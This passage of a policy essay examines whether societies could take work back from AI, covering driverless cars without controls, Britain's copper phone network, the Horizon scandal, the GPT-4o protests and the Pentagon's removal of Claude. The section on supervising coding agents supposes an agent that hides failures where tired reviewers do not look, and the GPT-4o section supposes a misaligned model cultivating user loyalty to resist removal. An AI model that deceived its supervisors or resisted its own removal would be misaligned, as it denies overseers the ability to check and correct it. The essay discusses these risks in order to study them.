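Legislators can impose a duty much more directly than courts. After an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress ordered airlines to install a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. Europe later did the same. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed a controller who had contradicted the system. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when a controller contradicts it. No government seems to have repealed its requirement, and governments have little reason to, because the system works and a controller cannot react as fast.

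The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024. American regulators adopted a similar rule in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029, and the main carmakers' association sued to overturn it.

Governments have dropped other requirements of this kind. Many American cars sold from 1973 would not start unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this, and in October 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring such systems. In 1975 a new American braking standard in effect forced makers of heavy lorries to fit computerised antilock brakes. The brakes proved unreliable, and in 1978 a federal court struck down that part of the standard. Regulators required antilock brakes again from 1997, after the technology had improved.

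Both reversals came early and were easy in practice, because drivers could still fasten a belt or press a brake pedal. A mandate to use AI in diagnosis could also be easy to reverse at first, while a radiologist still reads each scan. It would become much harder to repeal if hospitals then stopped employing radiologists.

### Laws that keep a decision with people

Other laws restrict delegation to AI. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse insurance cover on the grounds that a treatment isn't medically necessary. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, though therapists may use it for administration. German authorities can issue a fully automated decision only if legislation allows it and an official would have no discretion in the case.

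These laws keep people employed in the role but may not keep them competent. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor working at that speed would satisfy a rule that required only a signature, but would get hardly any practice judging claims. The Illinois law protects skill better because the therapist has to do the work.

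European data-protection law restricts decisions made solely by a machine if they seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, which makes it harder to avoid the restriction by having a person formally approve the machine's result. The EU AI Act adds separate requirements for human oversight. But a later parliament can weaken laws that protect human decisions. In 2025 Britain loosened the rule it had inherited from the EU, so that organisations can automate many more important decisions as long as people can challenge them and ask for a human to step in.

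### How quickly a legal duty can end

A legislature can end a duty within months, as Congress did with the seat-belt device, but a regulator has to give reasons. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983 because the regulator had not justified it properly. A regulator that only suspected an AI was misaligned might have trouble defending the permanent repeal of a rule requiring its use, though it could probably suspend the rule in an emergency.

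Duties that judges create are harder to remove. In 1974 Washington's supreme court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a cheap glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The next year the state legislature passed a law to restore the standard of judging doctors by their profession's usual practice. In 1979 the same court decided that the law's wording left the 1974 rule in place.

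Fear of lawsuits may keep a technology in use even after evidence turns against it. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined those predictions, but juries kept awarding damages, and Froomkin and colleagues put its use at about 85% of American births. An obstetrician who went back to listening to the heartbeat at intervals might have good scientific support and still worry about being sued.

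No sensible court would blame a hospital for switching off an AI reader that a regulator had announced was faulty. The legal risk is greater when the hospital only suspects a fault. If it stops using the AI and then misses a cancer, the patient has a strong claim, whereas a hospital that keeps using it can say that it followed normal practice. The risk of liability therefore leads the hospital to tolerate more suspicion before it stops. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting hospitals that suspend an AI on reasonable safety grounds and tell the regulator why.

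Froomkin and colleagues prefer a standard of care that requires both an AI and a doctor who takes a meaningful part in the diagnosis. They accept that this would be expensive and that courts would have to decide what "meaningful" means. They also consider a tax on medical AI to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists, who would check the systems and label new images. They think simply excusing doctors who don't use AI would achieve less, because hospitals would still want to save money by replacing doctors.

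Courts could also use the *T.J. Hooper* decision to protect the role of people who can take over when AI fails. The tugs in that case had radios, but the owner had left it to the captains to keep them working. A hospital with reading rooms and manuals but no one able to read a scan would be in a similar position when its AI failed. A judge who followed Hand could find the hospital negligent, even if every other hospital had done the same, provided that keeping a few competent readers would have cost less than the harm they could be expected to prevent.

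## Redesign that removes the controls and roles people would need

A hospital could keep a few skilled radiologists and still be unable to go back to human reading if its new equipment no longer displayed images for them. Automation is usually first added to systems designed for people. An autopilot flies an aircraft that still has controls for a pilot, and the AI at S:t Göran took over a job designed for a second human reader. Once nobody uses the controls, designers have a reason to leave them out, because that saves money or space, or allows a design that the controls would have ruled out.

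Some redesigns are easy to undo. A company that has hidden the manual mode in a menu, or moved its staff to another department, could bring them back within weeks. Going back is much harder if the manufacturer never built any controls, or if the buildings and suppliers are gone. Engineers needed old manual switches on Ukraine's electricity grid after a cyberattack in 2015, although such switches can look redundant in normal use.

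### Cars without a steering wheel

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acknowledges that American regulators wrote their car safety rules for vehicles with drivers. The brake standard requires a foot pedal and a parking brake worked by hand or foot, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. Another rule requires a tyre label on the "driver's side", which many driverless cars don't have, according to the National Law Review.

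These rules required a company selling a driverless car to leave in the pedal, which preserved a human fallback even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. General Motors stopped work on its Origin vehicle in 2024 partly because it was unsure how regulators would treat the missing controls, according to the trade publication TTNews.

A company can get such a car onto the road by certifying that it meets the rules or by asking for an exemption. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has tried both. It certified its own vehicle in 2022, but NHTSA questioned the certification, and the two sides were stuck for about two years until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026). In August 2025 it got one for demonstrations (Claims Journal, *Amazon’s Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator*, 2025).

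Zoox then applied to run a commercial service. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the Federal Register's summary of the application, says the vehicle has no brake pedal because Zoox designed it never to be driven by a person. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight safety standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Amazon hopes to eventually build up to 10,000 a year.

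NHTSA granted the exemption on the ground that following the rules would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as an ordinary one. This is a sensible test of how well the vehicle works, but it does not cover how people would manage if the software had to be withdrawn. NHTSA can limit where and how Zoox operates, and it can oversee recalls, such as Zoox's recall of its software over a problem with driving through heavy smoke. These measures can reduce the service or repair the software, but they do not let a person take over the driving.

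Tesla took the route that Zoox had given up. On 3 September 2026 it began offering paid rides in Austin, Texas, in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and told NHTSA that the car met every applicable federal motor vehicle safety standard (FMVSS). If that is right, Tesla needs no exemption and has no limit on production. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its record of the audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), gives the number of Cybercabs as about 1,000.

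In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that people will never drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. It had already proposed similar changes for windscreen wipers, defrosters and the gear display, and in October it proposed further equipment rules (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). Companies may no longer need individual exemptions once these changes are complete, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. In September NHTSA said that it expected to finish in the coming months and that the existing standards applied until then.

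NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argues that for a vehicle no human will ever drive, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls." He has a point, because a passenger who grabbed the wheel could cause a crash, and most passengers would not be ready to take over in an emergency. But controls can be useful when the car is parked or stranded, or when its owner has lost confidence in the software. The proposals would let manufacturers decide whether to install controls, but companies have little reason to pay for a fallback that mostly benefits other people.

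### What it would cost to put the controls back

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, still uses cars with steering wheels. If it had to withdraw its software, it could hire people to drive them. Zoox's vehicle has four seats that face inwards (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). Before a person could drive it, it would need a steering wheel, pedals, and a driver's seat with a clear view of the road.

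The Cybercab may be easier to convert. Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026) reports that testers have driven prototypes with a steering wheel and pedals, and that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in 2025 that the company would fit them if it had to. Tesla can therefore build a version with controls, but adding them to a finished car could be much harder if the production model lacks the mountings or wiring.

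Tesla may already have told NHTSA how hard it would be to refit the Cybercab with controls. The audit record describes the car as lacking "permanently attached" controls, and NHTSA asked Tesla, as one of 21 questions, whether it had used temporary controls to certify the car. If temporary controls can drive a production Cybercab, refitting could be fairly cheap. But *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla marked its whole reply confidential.

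Leaving the controls out doesn't seem to save much. In 2022 NHTSA expected it to lower costs slightly, but part of the saving would go on other equipment, such as better protection for whoever sits in the old driver's position (Carrier Management, 2022). No public estimate of the cost of refitting the controls seems to exist, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a wheel and pedals add $1,000 to the price of a new car and cost $10,000 to fit later. An owner who cared only about these costs should order them if the chance of needing them is above 10%. If refitting cost $30,000, the threshold would fall to about 3%. The owner is unlikely to have to pay much more than that, because they could buy an ordinary car instead.

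A city would not lose much if it had to stop a few thousand robotaxis today, because it still has buses and ordinary cars, and most adults can drive. Stopping them would be harder if most of the city's vehicles had no controls and few young people had learned to drive. The city would then need driving instructors as well as new steering wheels. Robotaxis are a long way from that point, so the regulatory records show that companies can remove the controls from a vehicle, but provide little evidence about whether a society could become unable to drive.

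### From switchboards to broadband

The telephone network has gone through a similar redesign over more than a century. At first an operator connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912, at Epsom, but operators went on connecting long-distance calls for decades. Callers in Bristol began dialling their own in 1958, and the last manual exchange, at Portree on the Isle of Skye, closed in 1976. Even then, a pair of copper wires still ran from each home to the exchange, so in principle someone could have built a new switchboard and connected the wires to it.

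Broadband removes that possibility too, because calls travel as packets of data and an operator would have no circuit to connect. Openreach, the company that runs most of Britain's lines, stopped selling new analogue phone lines in September 2023. Its owner, BT, has postponed switching off the analogue network from the end of 2025 to January 2027. Openreach also plans to close about 4,600 of its roughly 5,600 exchange buildings by the early 2030s, and BT has begun to pull out old copper cables and sell the metal.

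Hardly anyone would want the operators back, and they could not handle today's traffic. But the copper lines also served as a fallback. The exchange powered the phone, so people could call for help during a power cut, and many elderly and disabled people had alarms that relied on the line. In December 2023, after some alarms had failed, phone companies agreed with the government to pause compulsory transfers to the new service.

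They could pause because the copper was still in the ground. In a few years they won't be able to in most places, and batteries and mobile connections will have to solve any remaining problems. These are probably cheaper than rebuilding the old network, and they may be good enough. So removing the old network matters mainly if someone later discovers a need that the new one cannot meet.

### Code that few people have read

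To take back software from AI, a company needs people who understand the code well enough to change it safely. Keeping a copy of the code costs almost nothing, unlike keeping an old phone network, but it doesn't preserve that understanding. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers build up a partly tacit theory of how a program works and why, and that the program effectively dies when the team that holds this theory breaks up. If AI agents write and maintain a program, perhaps no person ever had such a theory. In that case, bringing back retired programmers would not help, just as nobody could have told the Fogbank engineers about the impurity.

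Companies usually expect people to supervise these agents and approve their work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People get tired and approve without looking closely. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, even experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became detached from the code they had to review and then had trouble fixing simple faults.

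Poor supervision could also make the agents worse. If a developer trains an agent to win approval, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write summaries that are easy to skim and leave out problems. If an agent could predict what its supervisor would not check, it could hide its failures there. This would be an easy way for a misaligned agent to avoid being stopped, since the company would still have a person in charge and a record of approvals.

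*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't establish how common any of this is. Some of its evidence is thin, including developers' accounts of their own experience and the small MIT study of essay writers. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to follow as they happen. The difference is real, but people could also adapt by letting agents do less or by checking only the actions that would be hard to undo.

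In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. This is some evidence that agents have not replaced people entirely. People who steer a change must at least know what it is for, which is part of what Naur meant by a theory.

But the figure does not measure how well they know the code, because someone can steer an agent with a one-line instruction and never read the result. A better measure would be how long engineers take, without AI, to find and fix a fault in code they approved a few months earlier. At a company making 1,000 changes a week, the other 12% would also amount to more than 6,000 changes a year made without human help.

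Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors maintain their skills by practising without AI and by forming their own judgement before seeing the AI's, much as others have proposed for radiologists. They also suggest that companies plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them. All of these measures take time, and the researchers note that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

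AI could also make unfamiliar code easier to take over, since an agent can explain a program and write the documentation that human programmers often neglect. An organisation switching AIs because of price would benefit a lot from this, but one that suspected its AI of deceiving it would have to check the explanations independently.

### Work that passes between agents

When one agent hands its work directly to another, there may be no step where a person would normally see it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that a small misunderstanding of what someone wanted can spread quickly through a long chain of agents, because each agent carries out any request that does not break a clear rule. It proposes that agents recognise ambiguous requests and question them or ask a person to check. For this to work, there must be people who know enough to answer.

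How many agents one person can reliably supervise depends on the task. Suppose an agent makes 20 important decisions an hour, and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Supervising that agent is then a full-time job. Someone supervising ten such agents would have 18 seconds per decision.

Taking back one step in a chain of AI agents could be awkward even for a skilled person. If five agents each need a minute, the job takes five minutes, but if a person takes an hour to do one of the steps, it takes 64 minutes. The person would also need a screen that shows the work in readable form, and the next agent would have to accept what they produced.

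Removing job roles can also make delegation harder to undo. When a company abolishes the post of purchasing clerk, it may also delete the clerk's access to the ordering system, remove the authority to approve payments, and stop updating the manual. It could restore any of these within days, so the redesign is reversible while former clerks still work elsewhere in the company. A log of a million agent actions is a poor substitute for the manual, because a newcomer needs to learn what to do and what to ignore. This is true even though agents may leave better records than people did, since software can log every step.

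Redesign becomes harder to undo when other companies redesign their work as well. If suppliers close their sales offices and take orders only from AI agents, the clerks a company rehires will have nobody to call.

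## Who defends an AI system once it is embedded

An organisation may be able to take work back from an AI at a reasonable cost and still not do it, because the people who benefit from the system fight harder than those who would benefit from its removal. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose withdrawing a faulty system would be worth £5 a year to each of 10 million people and would cost its vendor £20 million a year. The public would gain £50 million a year in total, but hardly anyone will write to a politician over £5, while the vendor can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Political scientists say such a system has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

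The best evidence that an industry can block a reversal comes from cases in which a system's defenders stopped or delayed its removal. A large industry does not necessarily have that power.

### What "too big to fail" meant in 2008

A bank is too big to fail if its bankruptcy would do so much damage that the government feels it must step in. Banks owe money to each other and to depositors who can withdraw it at any time, so one failure can spread within days. When the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt on 15 September 2008, lending between banks nearly stopped. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and in October Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system.

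Lenders who expect a government rescue have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing within a year, and its lenders would then lose everything. They have to charge about 11% interest to break even. If they believe there is an 80% chance that the government would repay them, their risk of loss drops to 2%, and they can charge about 2% even though the company is no safer.

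OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at an event in November 2025 that a federal "backstop" would lower the cost of financing AI chips and let a company borrow more on top of its investors' money, according to an exchange printed by The Blaze, a conservative American outlet. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quotes him as reasoning that the United States had at least five leading AI developers, so others would replace one that failed.

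In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House in writing for tax credits and loans, and wanted a tax credit for chip factories extended to data centres. She suspected the company of entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have no choice but to rescue it. The requests are on record, but Warren offered no direct evidence of that motive, and companies in many industries ask for subsidies.

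### Saving a company or saving its service

A government might rescue an AI company because its bankruptcy would cause its lenders to fail, or because its customers could not do without its service. Only the customers' dependence makes delegation hard to reverse.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, warns in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that banks, insurers and pension funds are financing much of the AI construction through arrangements that obscure who would bear the losses. He thinks investors may be counting on a rescue like the one in 2008.

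In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) argues that technology companies are not like banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He is right that OpenAI has no depositors who could all demand their money on the same day. But heavily indebted borrowers can endanger their lenders in any industry, so whether the comparison with the 2008 financial crisis is valid depends on who holds the debt.

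Even a large bankruptcy need not interrupt an AI service. American law lets a bankrupt company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, and a buyer could take over its models and data centres. The government could also protect customers without protecting investors. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, regulators guaranteed all its deposits but did not protect its shareholders. Conversely, a hospital could be unable to manage without software from a company too small for its bankruptcy to noticeably affect any bank. The $3 trillion is therefore evidence of how bad a financial crisis might be, but not of whether anyone could withdraw an AI.

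Companies that spend this much on data centres have a strong interest in continued delegation, because they have to pay for the centres whether or not anybody uses them. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave more people a similar interest. The company sold about $81 billion of shares and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Its shareholders would lose money if a regulator suspended its models, but nobody has yet tested whether they could prevent a suspension. A listed company also has to publish its accounts and the risks it faces, which helps its critics as well as its investors.

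Construction workers also have a stake in AI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs estimates construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. These workers have good reason to oppose a halt to construction, but much less reason to care whether a hospital keeps its AI reader, since a finished data centre needs far fewer people.

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics, but not all on the same side. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and favours light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. The two groups disagree mostly about rules for developers, and their spending could greatly influence those rules without preventing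 any customer from going back to human work.

Schiff wants Congress to announce now that it will not rescue the industry. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats for the same commitment. Lenders may not believe such a promise, because a government facing a crash would be under great pressure to break it. As Schiff recounts, officials insisted before 2008 that the trouble in the mortgage market was contained, and then begged Congress for a bailout. Schiff also wants regulators to reduce risk and debt before a crisis, which would probably achieve more, since a promise not to intervene is easier to keep when a failure would do less damage. A promise to switch off a dangerous AI is likewise more believable if its users have a fallback.

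### The Post Office's defence of Horizon

The British Post Office insisted for almost 20 years that Horizon, a faulty computer system, was reliable. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu ran it, and the Post Office introduced it across its branches in 2000. Subpostmasters run most branches as their own businesses, and their standard contract made them responsible for any shortfall (House of Lords Library, 2024). When bugs in Horizon made money seem to be missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

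Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, reported problems with Horizon in 2000. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one fault had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. The prosecutions nevertheless continued until 2015. In December 2019 Peter Fraser, a High Court judge, found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that the original version of Horizon was not robust and that its bugs could cause false shortfalls. He accused the Post Office of "institutional obstinacy" and compared its position to maintaining that the earth is flat. According to The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025), a public inquiry has since concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version could make errors.

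More than 900 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions. The law cleared 605 people in England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025), and courts had already cleared another 101. A separate Scottish law had cleared 64 by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*. The total of 770 excludes Northern Ireland and about 200 cases in England and Wales in which officials still needed more information.

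Olson's argument helps explain why the truth took so long to come out. Each subpostmaster saw only the shortfall in one branch and had little chance of proving that the software had caused it. Fujitsu kept records of known errors, but the claimants received thousands of them only in 2019, during and after the trial. By then, more than 500 subpostmasters had sued as a group. The Post Office had spent over £13.9 million on the case by June 2019, when the claimants had quantified about £18 million in losses. Computer Weekly's *Subpostmasters proved right on IT system failures* reports that the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which the claimants could expect to keep at most £11 million after legal fees and their funders' share.

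The Post Office was also protecting its own past decisions. Each conviction that relied on Horizon probably made a fault harder to admit, because the admission would cast doubt on all the earlier convictions. Embarrassment and liability can thus make reliance on a system harder to reverse, even when nobody has lost the skills to work without it. One of the Post Office's lawyers called the court case an "existential threat" to its business model. Compensation had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026).

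A government department that had used an AI to refuse benefits or accuse people of fraud would have similar reasons to dismiss signs of a fault. An organisation that blames users for every anomaly, as the Post Office did, may never suspect that its AI is misaligned.

Horizon is still running, seven years after the judgment. The Post Office has apologised and wants to get rid of it, so stubbornness no longer explains the delay. In an internal paper shown at the trial, the Post Office predicted tough negotiations with Fujitsu because it did "not hold the power", and said Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow". Fujitsu was not a party to the case. The Post Office later dropped its own replacement project after costs rose sharply, and in November 2025 it agreed to pay Fujitsu another £41 million to keep Horizon until March 2027.

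Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* says that the consultancy Accenture will take over running Horizon while Accenture and two other companies supply a new system. Nobody proposes to have more than 11,500 branches keep their accounts by hand. Horizon is strong evidence that an institution can block the correction of a faulty system for many years, and that a system can remain in place long after its owner stops defending it.

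### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people defend an AI because they are fond of it. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers.

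*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. In 402 of them (27%), people expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as companionship. Others had practical complaints. One user said that losing the model without notice had damaged their business. Many resented losing the choice. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning." These studies cover people who felt strongly enough to post, so they cannot show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

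OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it in their own products. The company gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). This figure understates the model's following, because free users could not choose it. If 5% of users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access, which is still a small minority. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer and easier to customise in response to complaints.

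The protesters therefore won six months and some influence over the replacement, but could not save a model that its owner wanted to retire. They might have had more success against a regulator if the company had been on their side. Some American military users also resisted losing Anthropic's Claude in 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. GPT-4o could have had this effect without any plan to protect itself. A misaligned model that could plan might cultivate this loyalty deliberately, and its users would defend it sincerely.

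### Voters, regulators and rivals

Opponents of AI can organise too. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states. The news organisation Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These harms are concentrated among the neighbours, while the benefits are spread over AI users everywhere, so by Olson's reasoning the opponents should find it easier to organise.

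These votes show that local people can block construction, but blocking it does not remove AI from any office or hospital, and a company can build somewhere else. If enough places refused, computing power might become more expensive, and human work would compete better on price. The same voters may still use AI every day and object to losing it.

Financial regulators worry more directly about dependence. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, warned that financial firms could come to rely on a small number of AI suppliers. A year later European authorities named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector and placed them under direct oversight. They also require banks to plan how they would leave a supplier. These measures address the possibility that a service is too embedded to interrupt, even if its owner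 is in no financial trouble. They are precautions and don't prove that a bank could no longer manage without a particular AI.

Rival companies may be the most effective opponents of an established vendor, because they have money and each stand to gain a lot from its removal. Accenture gains work as Fujitsu leaves Horizon, and several AI developers would compete for OpenAI's customers if it failed. But rivals gain only if another vendor takes over. If a hospital went back to two human readers, no AI company would get the contract, so vendors that normally compete could all oppose the change. The professionals who would do the work have the most to gain from such a return. Their unions and professional bodies could speak for them, but those organisations lose members and money as more work is delegated to AI.

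## What happened when automated systems were withdrawn

In 2026 the American military stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and turned to rival companies. The change took seven months, even though the defence secretary had ordered it and the rivals were eager for the work. Most cases in which people took tasks back from automated systems and did them themselves involved simpler software, and several were emergencies.

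### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude became available on the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024. The military used it mainly to search and summarise intelligence reports, including in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and was not connected to weapons.

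Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and gave it six months to hand its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used Claude in the war.

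Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August, but the deadline soon slipped. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Each level of the bureaucracy also had to write its own order, and the Air Force took until 21 May to issue one that was less than a page long. Units could apply to keep Claude longer, but only for critical missions with no workable alternative, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports.

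Many users did not want to give up Claude. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, staff and contractors called it better than the alternatives. Some were deliberately slow to replace it because they were still building automated workflows with it, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Joe Saunders, who runs a military contractor, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

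Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude, because software companies build on each other's products and a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude. A contracts lawyer quoted by Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, said that even open-source code could have come from Anthropic. Palantir had built parts of Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild them. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*.

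On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, an official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the BBC's reporting, contradicts Michael by describing Claude as still part of Maven more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military had used Claude until late September, including for operations against Iran. But according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, a Marine Corps colonel had said as early as 20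 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Different users may have switched at different times. The date of the switch remains uncertain because Michael had reason to report quick progress and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

Courts disagreed about whether the ban was legal. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked it in March and ruled in August that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Hegseth had also blacklisted the company under a second law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in September by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). While the cases were open, contractors that fully removed Claude risked having to put it back, which gave them another reason to delay removing it.

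### Why this was replacement and not reversal

Within hours of Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military's classified networks, and by September people were using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven. The only sign in these accounts that any delegation was reversed is an official's remark that staff were doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel.

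A full return to human analysts would have meant fighting the war at a much slower pace. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That increase came from the whole system, not from Claude alone, but no commander would readily give up even part of it in the middle of a war.

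Nobody has published a measurement of how the switch affected performance. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. One contractor had complained months earlier that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which did not let users build AI agents or connect it to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the new models.

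The new models also make different mistakes, and Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's typical errors and miss the new ones. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model is simple, so much of the seven months probably went on approvals, rebuilding software and retraining. Even so, the military finished much sooner than Saunders' estimate suggested. He may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have approved the new systems unusually fast.

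Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, and he wants it to use several. This is sensible protection against a supplier that goes bankrupt, falls behind or refuses a contract, but it doesn't help analysts stay able to work without AI.

The Pentagon's March memo called Claude an unacceptable risk in all the department's systems, but the military kept using it in a war for months. The case shows how long removal can take when a department is in no hurry to switch a system off before its replacement is ready. It doesn't show that a government would keep using an AI it suspected of being misaligned, because officials may never have thought Claude was dangerous. The dispute was about contract terms, and Judge Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its views.

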